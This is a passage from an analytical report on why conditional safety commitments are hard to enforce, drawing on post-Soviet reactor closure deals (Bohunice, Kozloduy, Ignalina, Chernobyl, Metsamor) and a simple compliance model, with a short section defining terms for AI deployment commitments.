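# Enforcing safety commitments made as conditions of accession or treaty membership, from reactor closures to AI deployment

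## What a conditional safety commitment is and why it is hard to enforce

On 31 December 2008 Slovakia shut down the second reactor of its Bohunice V1 nuclear power plant because it had promised to when it joined the European Union (EU) in 2004. Ten days later, after Russian gas had stopped arriving, the Slovak government ordered preparations to restart the reactor, as Balogová reported in *Reactor ready; not yet reactivated* (2009).

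The closure was a conditional safety commitment, which is a promise to shut, upgrade or restrict something dangerous in return for something the promising party wants. The wider practice is called conditionality: one side grants a reward (money, membership, access to a market) only if the other side meets stated conditions. Conditionality used to be found mainly in loans from the International Monetary Fund, as Van Oudenaren recounts in *The Limits of Conditionality* (2001). After the collapse of communism, the EU, NATO and the Council of Europe used it for purposes ranging from abolishing the death penalty to privatising state monopolies, and Western governments used it to get Soviet-built reactors upgraded or closed.

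The promisor is the party that makes the safety commitment, here Slovakia, and the promisee is the party that sets the condition and offers the reward, here the EU. Accession is the process of joining an existing union or treaty on agreed terms. Gateva (2010), in *Post-Accession Conditionality*, divides EU accession into four stages: before negotiations, during negotiations, between the end of negotiations and formal entry, and after entry, when some special monitoring or protective measures may still apply. Most enforcement problems involve promises that fall due after entry.

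A party that keeps its promise gives something up, which this report calls the compliance cost. It may be electricity, revenue or, for a company, time to market. At Bohunice, Slovakia gave up cheap power. The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, reports in *Nuclear Power in Slovakia* that the two V1 reactors produced electricity at half the average cost of all Slovak sources, and that closing the first one removed about 9% of the country's supply.

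### Three meanings of "enforceable"

Calling a commitment enforceable can mean that a court can rule on a breach, that a breach will leave the promisor worse off, or that a breach is physically difficult to carry out. A commitment can be much more enforceable in one of these senses than in another.

The Bohunice promise was about as legally firm as such promises get. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (Euratom) No 549/2007* (2007) gives the dates, 31 December 2006 for the first reactor and 31 December 2008 for the second, and a protocol to the accession treaty contains the commitment itself. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could therefore respond to a breach with an infringement procedure, its legal action against a member state that breaks EU law. This can end in fines set by the EU's Court of Justice. But a fine comes only at the end of a court case, and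 a government that expects a blackout this week may decide to break the commitment and accept the fine.

Little physically prevented Slovakia from breaking its promise. Fuel was still in the reactor core, and the prime minister expected a restart to take no more than three or four days. The Slovak nuclear regulator told Balogová that the plant could not remove the second reactor's fuel until 2011, and that nobody could dismantle anything while the fuel was there. In January 2009 Slovakia had not yet taken what this report calls an irreversible step, a physical or legal act that makes going back on a commitment slow or difficult, such as removing fuel or destroying equipment.

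### The commitment problem in numbers

A small model shows why conditional safety commitments are hard to enforce. Its numbers are illustrative and were chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

Let R be the value of the reward to the promisor and C the compliance cost. Before entry the question is whether to take the deal at all, and the promisor takes it if

R > C.

With R = 100 and C = 30, it gains 70 by joining and keeping its commitment, so it signs, and may well do so sincerely.

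Now suppose that the promise falls due after entry. The promisor already has the 100, and it will have the 100 whether it closes the plant or not. R has therefore dropped out of the comparison. What remains is the compliance cost on one side and, on the other, whatever a breach would bring down on the promisor. Let p be the chance that the promisee detects a breach and L the loss that follows detection. The promisor complies only if

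p × L > C.

With p = 0.8 and L = 20, the expected loss from a breach is 16. That is less than the 30 the promisor saves by breaching, so it breaks the promise and ends up with 84 instead of 70. Better inspection would not help, because even if the promisee were certain to notice the breach, the promisor would lose only 20.

Economists call this a time consistency problem, and Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's work on it earned them the 2004 economics prize. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) gives the example of a government that pledges a tax cut to attract investment, then withdraws it to raise revenue once the investors have built their factories. The government need not be acting in bad faith. Its goals may stay the same throughout, but once the investment has been made, the tax cut is no longer needed to attract it.

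Politicians have understood this without the algebra. Van Oudenaren recalls that while Spain was applying to join the European Community, Margaret Thatcher advised its prime minister, Felipe González, to get in first and renegotiate afterwards. Writing in 2001, before any of the reactor states had joined, Van Oudenaren also questioned what leverage the Commission, the Court and the other members would have over closure pledges once those states were inside. When Prime Minister Robert Fico defended the Bohunice order in 2009, he made roughly the comparison p × L < C, arguing that the damage to the accession treaty was much smaller than the damage Slovakia would otherwise suffer.

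The inequality has precedent in the study of treaties. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that a punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the violator could gain from the breach, but need not match the harm done to others. They also show how fast the required punishment grows as agreements become more demanding. In their example, two states with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them, and each can respond to cheating by raising its own tariffs. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a cut of 5%. Even permanent retaliation can protect a cut of only about 37%, and agreements that require larger cuts collapse.

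There are two obvious repairs. The promisee can hold back part of the reward until it has verified that the promisor has kept its word (verification being whatever means the promisee has of finding out). A part of a reward paid only after a verified step is a tranche. Suppose that the promisee keeps back 40 of the 100. A promisor whose breach comes to light now loses the 40 as well as the original 20, so that the expected loss is

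0.8 × 60 = 48,

which exceeds 30, and the promisor complies. It would have been enough to hold back anything more than 17.5. With the full 40 held back, the promisee could also make do with much poorer inspection, because compliance pays as long as the chance of detection stays above one half.

The other repair is to reduce the gain from breach. In the second inequality, C is what the promisor saves by breaking its promise, which depends on how much it can still recover. If it has already emptied and cut up the reactor, restarting means building a new one. Suppose an irreversible step reduces C to 5. The expected loss of 16, which was too small to deter breach before, is now more than enough.

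Each repair has a drawback. An irreversible step helps only if the promisor takes it before receiving the reward, since otherwise the promise to take the step is just another promise that falls due after entry. But then the promisor bears the whole burden first and has to trust the promisee to deliver the reward. Providing the reward in tranches spreads the risk more evenly, but not every reward can be divided. The EU did divide its funding for Bohunice. The Council of the European Union provided EUR 90 million for 2004 to 2006 and a further EUR 423 million for 2007 to 2013, with a right to review the later sum in the light of progress and to recover money after audits. But the main reward was membership, which Slovakia received in full on the day it joined.

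C can also change. The Bohunice order came when Slovakia had lost 97% of its gas supply, according to EU figures that World Nuclear News reported in *Slovak nuclear plant to restart in days?*, and a reactor is worth far more in a winter like that than in an ordinary one. If a crisis doubles C in the model from 30 to 60, the tranche of 48 that was ample before no longer protects the promise. Irreversible steps withstand this kind of shock much better, because a plant that takes years to rebuild can't help in a crisis that lasts weeks.

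That rigidity is also a fair objection to them, because binding rules leave a government unable to respond to unexpected events. The Nobel Prize summary notes this drawback in monetary policy. Treaty drafters sometimes address it with a safeguard clause, which allows temporary exceptions or protective measures under stated conditions. The clause gives the promisor a lawful way to handle a real emergency, but a promisor that has merely changed its mind can also argue that the clause applies.

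### Why the promisee may not carry out its threat

In the model so far, the promisee always acts when it detects a breach. But withholding a reward harms the promisee too. It may lose a partner it wanted, or strand a half-finished project it has already paid for. It will carry out the threat only if the gains (money saved, a safer neighbour, a reputation that the next applicant will take seriously) outweigh these losses. A promisor that doubts the promisee will act gives the threat less weight. If it thinks the promisee would act on only half of the breaches it detects, the 48 in the previous example becomes 24, and the promise fails again.

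Foreign aid provides the best-documented version of this. Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, reports his earlier study of 200 structural adjustment programmes, in which lenders paid governments to carry out economic reforms. The share of the committed money that lenders paid out bore no relation to whether the government had carried out the reforms. He attributes much of this to how aid agencies budget. Once an agency has committed money to a country, it usually has no other use for it. Officials answer for how much they spend and seldom for results, and unspent money may mean a smaller allocation the next year. At the Swedish aid agency, many country departments made as much as 40% of the year's payments in the last two months of the budget cycle.

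Svensson calls his evidence preliminary, and an aid agency under pressure to spend differs from a union deciding whether to admit a member, so I wouldn't apply the zero correlation to accession treaties. His proposed remedy does apply, however. The donor promises a sum to a group of recipients and divides it according to how each performs. It then always has a better use for the money it withholds, so withholding it is no longer a sacrifice.

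### Enforcement or management

Members of what Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, including the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, do not accept that enforcement is the problem. They point out that states mostly comply with treaties and that punishment has had little to do with it. They argue that breaches usually come from vague wording, from governments that lack the capacity to do what they promised, or from economic and social changes that no government controls. They therefore recommend technical help, openness and patient discussion. They see punishment as burdensome, political and mostly a tool that strong states use on weak ones.

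Downs and colleagues accept the finding but reject the inference. States choose which treaties to sign, and they mostly choose ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. A high rate of compliance with undemanding promises is therefore very weak evidence about compliance with demanding ones. This seems right to me, and it matters a good deal for reactors, because a state that closes a working power station years before the end of its life is doing something very different from what it would otherwise have done. The managerial scholars still have a point about the causes of noncompliance, though. The 2009 gas crisis was the kind of outside shock they have in mind, and a larger fine would not have restored the gas supply.

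The parties must negotiate terms before anyone can enforce them. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, treats negotiation and enforcement as separate problems that affect each other. In the small model, the promisor's willingness to sign depends on R and C, and its willingness to perform depends on p, L and C. A promisee that presses for an earlier closure date raises C, which makes the promisor less willing both to sign and to perform, so the promisee may secure stricter terms that the promisor is less likely to keep.

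### The external incentives model

The external incentives model is the standard theory of how the EU gets applicants to change their laws and policies. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, restate it as a bargaining model. The EU offers a reward for meeting its conditions, and the applicant's government accepts if it values the reward above the domestic cost of meeting them. If the government fails to meet them, the EU typically withholds the reward without further punishment. Four factors decide how well this works.

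- *Clarity of the conditions.* Governments want to know exactly what they must do, and vague conditions lead them to delay, do too little or do the wrong thing. A named reactor and a calendar date leave little room for that. A promise to reach "a high level of safety" leaves plenty.
- *Size and speed of the rewards.* Membership attracts more compliance than association does, and a reward next year attracts more than one in a decade.
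- *Credibility of threats and promises.* The applicant has to believe both that the EU will refuse it entry if it fails and that the EU will admit it if it succeeds.
- *Adoption costs.* These include lost votes, resistance from groups that are able to block a measure, and plain lack of money or expertise.

Credibility is difficult because what strengthens the EU's threat to exclude an applicant can weaken its promise of entry. If the EU has little need of an applicant, its threat is easy to believe, but the applicant has more reason to doubt the promise. As talks advance and the EU spends money on preparing the applicant, entry becomes more certain and the threat of exclusion less credible. A rival power that offers similar rewards on easier terms weakens the EU's bargaining position throughout. Compliance is sometimes welcome rather than a burden, because the government wanted the reform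 anyway and can now blame Brussels for it.

The four factors fit the small model fairly well. Rewards are R and adoption costs are C, clarity makes a breach easier to detect and so raises p, and credibility covers the chance that the promisee will act. Entry also has the same effect in both. After entry, as Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier point out, EU institutions can no longer offer membership and must rely on sanctions, and even the largest of these harms a state far less than exclusion would have. They therefore expected compliance to worsen after entry, but the new members complied with single-market law better than expected.

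### The reactors that the West wanted closed

Two Soviet reactor designs come up repeatedly in the closure cases. One is the RBMK, the type that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. It uses graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to carry off the heat, and it descends from reactors that made plutonium for Soviet weapons. Its best-known flaw is a "positive void coefficient", which means that the reaction speeds up when cooling water turns to steam. This can make the reactor unstable at low power. Western experts concluded that new equipment could reduce this flaw but never remove it, while the Russian nuclear industry maintained that the right fixes would make the RBMK as safe as any other reactor. Van Oudenaren counts sixteen RBMKs running when the Soviet Union broke up, with eleven in Russia, three in Ukraine and two in Lithuania.

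The VVER-440/230 is an early pressurised water reactor, related to the most common Western type. Ten were operating at that time, four in Russia, four at Kozloduy in Bulgaria and two at Bohunice. Experts found no basic flaw in the concept, but they worried that the design lacked safety features, above all a containment structure (the sealed building that keeps radioactive material in after an accident) and adequate emergency cooling. They also worried about the steel pressure vessels, which grow brittle with age.

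From 1992 Western governments in effect sorted Soviet reactors into two groups. They treated the RBMK and the VVER-440/230 as "non-upgradable", to be given cheap short-term improvements and then closed, and the later VVER-440/213 and VVER-1000 as worth bringing up to standard. The label was always open to dispute for the VVER-440/230. Slovakia put new emergency cooling and modern controls into Bohunice V1 before closing it, and the World Nuclear Association notes that people cited the plant as a prime example of what upgrading could achieve. The Association represents the nuclear industry, so it has an interest in reporting this. Still, the dispute helps to explain why Slovak politicians thought of the closure as a concession made to gain admission and never quite as a safety measure, since a government that doesn't believe in the danger considers only what it gives up.

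### Terms for the AI cases

In this report, an AI model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour comes mostly from billions of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The developer sets the weights by training the model on data. The weights can be stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model or train it further, including to remove its safeguards.

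Computing power means the specialised chips on which developers train and run models, and the data centres that house those chips. Large models need a great deal of it. Chips are physical and expensive, so a government can count them and restrict their sale in a way it can't with a file.

Deployment means making a model available for use. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send in requests, in which case it can later add safeguards, turn customers away or withdraw the model. It can also publish the weights, but then it cannot get them back. A deployment commitment is a developer's promise about when, to whom and with which safeguards it will make a model available. Complying mainly means losing revenue and time to competitors.

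Many deployment commitments are if-then commitments, which take effect only when a stated trigger is reached. The trigger is usually a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability, such as the ability to give an untrained person serious help in making a biological weapon. Developers often run the tests for these abilities themselves, which gives them a large say in whether their own commitments ever take effect. Withdrawing a model from customers is also easy to undo. The weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can restore the service faster than Slovakia could have restarted a reactor with the fuel still in the core.

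## Grants in exchange for reactor closures in the 1990s

Western governments first tried to get the Soviet-built reactors closed with money alone. In July 1992 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met in Munich and agreed on a programme for the plants. In the short term they would pay for better equipment, operation and regulation. Later they would look at closing the less safe plants and making up the lost electricity from other sources, through lower demand or by upgrading newer reactors. They also agreed to create a fund for urgent safety work that no single donor's aid covered. It opened in February 1993 as the Nuclear Safety Account, and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), a new bank for the formerly communist countries, ran it. The European Community's share was ECU 20 million, according to CORDIS's *ECU 20 million for nuclear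 safety*. (The ECU was the unit of account that preceded the euro.)

The Munich programme set no explicit conditions, as Van Oudenaren points out, but donors soon added them. In its annual report for 1993, quoted in Green Left's *Bankers push nuclear power in eastern Europe*, the EBRD offered to finance nuclear projects from its own funds when this would lead to the closure of "high risk" reactors.

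The donors had limited options. They could afford grants for quick repairs, but finishing a half-built reactor cost far more, so they left that to lenders, who wanted assurance of repayment and added their own conditions. Opponents of nuclear power in the West wanted no reactor finished or upgraded at all, which would have left the donors with nothing to offer in exchange for closures. Supporters of nuclear power in the East were happy to take the upgrades and keep the old reactors too.

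### Bulgaria and the Kozloduy 1 dispute

Bulgaria signed first. Its Kozloduy plant had four VVER-440/230 reactors (units 1 to 4) and two newer VVER-1000s, and it produced 45.5% of the country's electricity in 1994. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had visited in 1990 and 1991 and found incomplete operating procedures, poor protection against radiation and no structured training for operators. They told the government that it was imprudent to keep running the reactors in that state. Bulgaria shut units 1 and 2 for repairs by November 1991 and restarted them in late 1992.

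In June 1993 the EBRD granted Bulgaria ECU 24 million from the Nuclear Safety Account for fire protection, control-room equipment, inspection of critical components and an emergency water supply. In return the government promised to close units 1 and 2 by the end of 1997 and units 3 and 4 by the end of 1998. No country had previously accepted explicit closure terms in exchange for Western aid. The terms were specific, so vagueness can't explain why Bulgaria missed these deadlines.

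By mid-1995 Bulgarian officials were claiming that, with proper maintenance, units 1 and 2 could run until 2004 and units 3 and 4 until at least 2010. An open dispute broke out that autumn over unit 1, which the state-owned operator, NEK, had stopped for routine maintenance. Western experts feared that the unit's pressure vessel had become so brittle that sudden cooling could make it fail. The G7 ambassadors in Sofia asked Bulgaria not to restart the unit without extensive further tests. The Bulgarians answered that their own institutes and Gidropress, the reactor's Russian designer, had already tested the vessel thoroughly, and they restarted the unit on 4 October.

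The European Parliament voted unanimously for an immediate shutdown. In Bulgaria, one commentator called signing the 1993 agreement "an act of national nihilism", and the chairman of the atomic energy committee said that nobody was entitled to set a deadline for the reactor.

A much narrower agreement ended the dispute. Bulgaria agreed to stop unit 1 in May 1996 and let contractors cut samples from the vessel. The European Commission agreed to pay about ECU 10.9 million for the tests and for fuel to generate more expensive replacement power. Bulgaria mostly kept this promise, which was easier to keep because it had to give up only some months of output rather than the reactor, and the Commission was helping to cover the cost of complying.

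The tests, at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, showed that the vessel was in better condition than many experts had predicted and could withstand a sudden cooling. The French and German reactor safety institutes conceded this but still considered the unit deficient in several other respects, and wanted further tests and major upgrades before it ran past the end of 1998. Unit 1 returned to the grid in January 1997, and the test results strengthened Bulgaria's case for keeping it running.

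By December 1997 NEK was planning upgrades that might extend the life of all four old units. In March 1998, three months after units 1 and 2 should have closed, the chairman of the state energy committee said all four would have to stay in service until 2004 or 2005. The EBRD agreed to the postponement the following month.

### Softer terms for Lithuania

Lithuania depended on nuclear power more than any other country. The two large RBMKs at its Ignalina plant supplied 88.1% of its electricity in 1993, and Western governments never seriously pursued a quick closure. In February 1994 the EBRD granted it ECU 33 million for short-term upgrades without setting a closing date. To run the first reactor beyond 30 June 1998, Lithuania would have to relicense it, after independent experts had checked its safety and a study had examined energy demand and the cost of further upgrades. Lithuania also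 agreed to close each reactor once its existing pressure tubes needed replacing. An RBMK holds its fuel in many separate tubes, which deteriorate with use, and the parties expected them to need replacing sometime between 1998 and 2004.

Using the reactor's ageing as the deadline had an advantage, because replacing the tubes is a big job and would be hard to hide. But the parties had left six years open to dispute, and Lithuania later refused to assure the EBRD and the Commission that it would not replace the tubes.

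In February 1997 an international panel reported that neither Ignalina's managers nor the Lithuanian regulator had cooperated adequately with the safety assessment. The panel put the cost of the necessary modifications at $120 million, nearly three times the grant, and advised against restarting either reactor after the maintenance planned for late 1997 unless Lithuania settled certain key safety issues. The government responded with a second upgrade programme. It also issued an energy strategy that treated Ignalina as the cheapest source of electricity for as long as the plant lasted. The account's donors moved the relicensing deadline from June 1998 to May 1999.

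Lithuania's own licensing system did more for safety than the deadline did. The regulator gave permission to run for only one year at a time, so it and the Western agencies working with it could press for improvements before each restart after maintenance. In 1999 it delayed the restart of Ignalina 1 until late July while it pressed for certain short-term upgrades. This was well short of closing the plant, but the regulator could use the same leverage every year.

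Russia had also accepted EBRD money in 1993. It agreed not to restart Kursk 1, an RBMK, without an adequate safety assessment, and to stop running its first-generation reactors. It soon broke these commitments. Van Oudenaren thinks the aid was too small relative to Russia's needs to give the West any leverage.

### The loan that Slovakia turned down

The EBRD offered Slovakia a much larger reward on harder terms. Work on four VVER-440/213 reactors at Mochovce had begun in 1984 and stopped for lack of money in 1990. The bank agreed in principle to lend DM 412.5 million so that a consortium led by the French utility Electricité de France (EdF) could finish two of them. The German utilities in the consortium would sell the surplus power in Germany, and the proceeds would service the loan. Euromoney described Mochovce as an $800 million transaction, the largest the bank had yet attempted. The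 EBRD set six conditions:

- finishing Mochovce had to be the most cost-effective option for Slovakia;
- Slovakia had to shut the two old reactors at Bohunice by 2000;
- it had to carry out everything that independent safety advisers recommended for Bohunice;
- it had to raise electricity prices;
- it had to ratify the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a new international treaty;
- a renowned firm with experience of running nuclear plants, which most people took to mean EdF, had to manage the project.

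The bank had earlier considered tying the start-up of the new reactors to the closure of the old ones, according to the campaign group WISE. That looks like the better design, because Slovakia would have had to close Bohunice V1 to get any use out of Mochovce. A deadline of 2000 could easily have fallen after the new reactors were running and the bank had paid out the loan.

Slovakia never signed. Multinational Monitor (1995) reported that just before the EBRD's directors were due to approve the loan, the Czech company Skoda Praha offered to finish the plant with Russian help for 30% less. Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar then withdrew the loan request, in March 1995 according to Van Oudenaren or in April according to Multinational Monitor. The government said it withdrew because of the loan's high cost and the demand to close Bohunice, according to BankTrack, another campaign group. Van Oudenaren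 also lists the demand for higher electricity prices as a reason.

In the small model, a promisor accepts a deal if its benefit, R, exceeds its cost, C. For Slovakia, R was only the advantage of finishing Mochovce with the EBRD over finishing it some other way. Skoda Praha's offer was cheaper and didn't require closing Bohunice, so the EBRD deal no longer had any advantage to offset the cost of the closure.

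The EBRD at least lost no money to a promise that Slovakia didn't intend to keep, but it is unclear whether anyone was safer. The Slovak nuclear regulator told Western governments in 1998 that the country's utility intended to run the old Bohunice reactors beyond 2000. Work on Mochovce went ahead under Skoda Praha, although the utility gave the safety-related work to a consortium of France's Framatome and Germany's Siemens, perhaps partly to win over the two countries.

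### Why the terms failed

The EBRD easily found out what Bulgaria was doing because Bulgarian officials announced it. But once the bank had paid out the grant, it had nothing left to withhold, because there were no later tranches. In the comparison p × L > C, the chance of detection (p) was close to 1, but the resulting loss (L) was close to zero.

Splitting the grant would have been awkward. The money was for fire protection and emergency cooling at reactors that might have an accident at any time, so the donors had good reason to spend it quickly. Leaving the reactors unrepaired would also have endangered the donors' own citizens, and Bulgaria could reasonably have doubted that the donors would carry out a threat to withhold the money.

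Splitting the money might not have been enough anyway. Bulgaria accepted new closing dates in 1999 in return for €200 million in grants and an invitation to negotiate EU membership. Half of ECU 24 million seems unlikely to have achieved the same two years earlier.

The upgrades then raised the cost of closing. NEK's programme for the four old units cost ECU 125.1 million, and NEK's own share, 57.8 million, was more than twice what the EBRD had given. The upgrades left the reactors in better repair and able to run for longer, so NEK would lose more years of electricity by closing on schedule. That loss was a reason to stay open, although the money already spent should not have affected the decision, since NEK could not get it back either way. So a grant meant to make four more years of operation tolerable also made operation beyond that more attractive. The same thing happened in Slovakia,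 where managers at Bohunice said they would have to run the old reactors past their planned shutdown dates to recover what they had invested.

Politics made things worse, because neither of Bulgaria's main parties wanted to keep the agreement. The Bulgarian Socialist Party returned to power after the elections of December 1994, and by the following autumn officials were more or less admitting that they did not intend to keep the previous government's agreement. In 1999 Ivan Kostov, a prime minister from the party that had lost in 1994, was still calling the Commission's demand for a firm timetable a "meaningless diktat".

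The governments could also turn to Russia, whose nuclear industry was short of money but could still offer cheap loans, long-term fuel contracts and a promise to take back spent fuel. It offered expert backing too, so when Western governments questioned the safety of the Kozloduy 1 reactor vessel, Bulgaria could cite the reactor's Russian designers.

Finally, the donors underestimated how much these countries would want to keep their old reactors. They expected governments to end energy subsidies, which would raise prices, reduce demand and make the oldest units no longer worth running. But reform came late, and governments kept electricity cheap. By 2001, none of these countries wanted fewer reactors than it had in 1991.

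### Did the upgrades reduce the risk anyway?

Van Oudenaren argues that closure by 1997 or 1998 would have been the best outcome, but that the grants achieved the second best. Donors paid for immediate repairs at plants that governments would not or could not close, and kept pressing for closure later. The worst course was to insist on early closure while offering too little to achieve it and leaving the reactors unrepaired. He thinks the West did more or less this in Ukraine and Armenia until 1995 or 1996.

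He notes in support that there had been no second Chernobyl, while conceding that nobody can prove the upgrades were the reason. The absence of an accident is in fact very weak evidence. About 26 reactors of the two oldest designs were running when the Soviet Union broke up, which makes 260 reactor-years in a decade. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe accident every year. The chance of getting through the decade without one is then

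0.999^260 ≈ 0.77.

A decade without an accident was likely with or without upgrades. If upgrades had cut the yearly risk to 1 in 10,000, the chance would have been about 0.97.

IAEA missions found significant improvements in operation, maintenance and management at Kozloduy's four old units, though safety still lagged behind international norms. According to the World Nuclear Association, an IAEA mission to Bohunice V1 in 2000 reported that Slovakia had appropriately addressed all the safety issues the agency had raised earlier. The German safety institute concluded that operators had modified the worst features of the RBMK at every working unit and that a repeat of the Chernobyl accident was "virtually impossible", though it still found the plants deficient in many ways.

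The upgrades worked, but the closure bargains were only partly responsible. The Slovak utility reported spending about $180 million of its own money on the second and larger Bohunice upgrade, and the RBMKs that became safer included the eleven in Russia, where Western conditions had no force.

The upgrades could also have lowered the yearly risk without lowering the total risk, because they helped to keep the reactors running. Kozloduy 1 and 2 were due to close four and a half years after the 1993 agreement, but the dates Bulgaria accepted in 1999 let them run for nearly ten. If the upgrades halved the yearly risk, ten years of operation carried about as much risk as five years without upgrades, slightly more than if Bulgaria had closed the units on time without upgrading them.

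That comparison is harsh on the donors because it assumes that Bulgaria would have closed the reactors on time. Bulgaria got 45% of its electricity from one plant and was never likely to close most of it in 1998 for ECU 24 million. If it would have run the units into the 2000s whatever the West did, the upgrades were a clear gain. Van Oudenaren concedes that Western-funded upgrades may have kept some reactors going longer than the old socialist system would have. On balance his defence still holds for Bulgaria, and more firmly for Lithuania, which had even fewer alternatives. But it covers only the repairs, and the closure promises contributed little to those, except perhaps by making it easier for Western governments to justify paying.

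### Chernobyl

Ukraine closed Chernobyl in December 2000, when it had said it would, even though it was not a candidate for EU membership. Its parliament had voted in August 1990 to close the plant's two operating reactors by 1995, but suspended that decision in October 1993.

For several years Western governments insisted that Ukraine close Chernobyl before receiving aid. Even European credits to help Ukraine pay for oil and gas imports depended on the closure, as the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Is Due to Be Closed by the Year 2000* reported in April 1995. That month President Leonid Kuchma pledged to close the plant by 2000, and his security adviser welcomed the West's move away from its earlier, more rigid position. In the haggling that followed, Ukraine at first wanted $4 billion but had relaxed that demand by October, according to Reeves (1995), in *Ukraine drops its price to shut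 Chernobyl*.

The G7, the European Commission and Ukraine signed a memorandum in Ottawa on 20 December 1995 that listed $498 million in grants and $1,809 million in loans. Of the grants, $349 million was for nuclear safety and decommissioning (dismantling a closed plant and dealing with its waste), $102 million for energy investment, $43 million for reform of the power sector and $4 million for planning how to help the plant's workers. The donors had committed the grants, but some of the loans still depended on feasibility studies.

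The memorandum contained no payment schedule and no penalty for missing the date, only a promise to meet at least once a year to review progress. Ukraine's environment minister, Yuri Kostenko, had announced in November that the talks were complete, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Chernobyl* noted then that the document was not legally binding.

Ukraine also had reason to worry that the G7 would not deliver the aid. In April 1996 it pressed the G7 for an agreement fixing the aid's sources and terms but failed to get one, the Jamestown Foundation reported. The same year, Kuchma committed Ukraine to closing reactor 1 by the end of December, according to the G7 Research Group, so the G7 could check half of the promise four years before the final date.

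The largest dispute was over two half-built reactors, Khmelnitsky 2 and Rovno 4, which Ukraine wanted to finish as replacements. In the memorandum both sides agreed to prepare loans for them, subject to "least-cost planning principles", which meant that the projects had to be part of the cheapest way of meeting Ukraine's demand for power. Opponents objected to closing one nuclear plant by paying for another. Econnect's campaign letter *Chernobyl No More* called the deal a catastrophe and put the cost of the two reactors at $890 million. At their 1997 summit in Denver, the G7 leaders were still promising to help Ukraine find funds for energy projects. Neither reactor was running when Chernobyl closed.

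Ukraine closed Chernobyl as promised, although no court could enforce the promise and the replacement power was not in place, while Bulgaria broke a commitment backed by a signed grant agreement. The main reason for the difference is probably that Ukraine had less electricity to lose. Chernobyl's two reactors supplied 5% of Ukraine's electricity, whereas Kozloduy supplied 45.5% of Bulgaria's and Ignalina 88.1% of Lithuania's. Ukraine also wanted to improve its long-term chances of joining the EU.

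The purpose of the grants also mattered. Bulgaria's paid for improvements that were most valuable if the reactors kept running, while much of Ukraine's was for dismantling a plant, money a government can make little use of until it closes one. The donors also kept paying long after the closure. The Nuclear Safety Account went on to finance a spent fuel store and a liquid waste treatment plant at Chernobyl, according to Sconosciuto, in *EBRD nuclear safety work gets boost from European Union*.

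### Metsamor

Independent Armenia has never closed its reactor. The Soviet government shut both first-generation VVER-440s at the Metsamor plant after the 1988 earthquake. After independence, Armenia had severe energy shortages, and the West generally ignored its requests for help until late 1994 or early 1995. By then Armenia was clearly ready to restart the second unit with Russian assistance, and it did so in 1995. The French and German safety institutes publicly deplored the decision, but the West had offered too little help, too late, to have much influence on it.

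The unit's design life ended in 2016, and the government extended it by ten years. In October 2021 the Armenian regulator licensed it until September 2026, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Armenia*. The government has since approved a $160 million programme of 103 measures to keep the reactor running until 2036, according to ARKA's *Armenian government approved the report on the repeated extension* (2026). The plant provides up to 40% of Armenia's electricity. The operator stopped the reactor for 153 days of work in 2026 and reconnected it to the grid on 1 September, according to Armenpress' *Armenian NPP back on power grid after maintenance*.

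The head of Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, said in Kommersant's *Лихачев обсудил с Арменией новый энергоблок мощностью около 1 ГВт* that the Armenian plant has received permission to continue operating. Interfax's *Подтверждена безопасность эксплуатации реактора Армянской АЭС до 2031 года* reports that Armenian and Russian representatives have agreed on documents that support safe operation until 2031. The regulator has yet to decide on a further five years of operation, to 2036.

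Rosatom also sets conditions, but for keeping the Armenian reactor open. It wants at least 70% of the contract work in return for guaranteeing safe operation until 2036, according to www1.ru's *Rosatom Ready to Extend the Service Life of the Armenian NPP* (2026). 1news.az's *Pashinyan* reports that Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan wants a new reactor to replace the old one eventually and hopes to settle the next steps in 2027.

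## How closure dates were written into the EU accession treaties

Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia, unlike Armenia, had a prospect of joining the EU. In the autumn of 1999 the European Commission made their progress towards membership depend on closing reactors. Within about two months, their governments accepted new closure dates, after years of missing, avoiding or refusing earlier ones.

Applicants agreed to closure dates even though the Commission had no safety law to hold them to. Applicants must adopt the *acquis*, the existing body of EU law, but Van Elsuwege (2008) explains in *The Uncertain Future of the Ignalina Nuclear Power Plant* that it contained no common nuclear safety standards, because the EU's treaties gave no specific legal basis for making any. Nuclear safety came into the talks as part of a "non-binding acquis".

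Every existing EU member has to agree to an accession treaty, so the members can ask a candidate country for things that EU law doesn't require, such as closing a reactor. They had agreed with the rest of the G7 in 1992 that the oldest Soviet reactor designs were not worth upgrading, and this became their position in the accession talks, according to the European Commission's *Nuclear Decommissioning Assistance Programme data* (2011).

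The EU could grant membership only as a whole, but it could decide when to open talks, when to close each chapter (a subject area of EU law, negotiated separately) and when to sign. Applicants valued each step, and the EU could withhold it until they made a firmer promise.

### Three governments give way in 1999

In 1997 the Commission told Lithuania that it could not start accession talks without a long-term energy strategy and a plan for decommissioning Ignalina. In early October 1999, according to India Environment Portal's *Lithuania approves N-plant unit closure in 2005* (1999), Lithuania's parliament voted 63 to 31 to close the first reactor by 2005, as long as the West helped to pay. Parliament put off a decision on the second reactor until 2004.

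Closing Ignalina was less of a sacrifice than it looks. The plant produced around 70% of Lithuania's electricity, but Lithuania had enough conventional power stations to manage without it, as Al Bawaba's *Lithuanian Government Endorses Program to Close Nuclear Reactor* reported. Early estimates put the cost of shutting the first reactor at €250 million, and foreign donors pledged about that much.

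Slovakia wanted to run Bohunice V1 until 2012. The EU told it this was unacceptable, and the government announced it was working on a plan to close both reactors by 2008.

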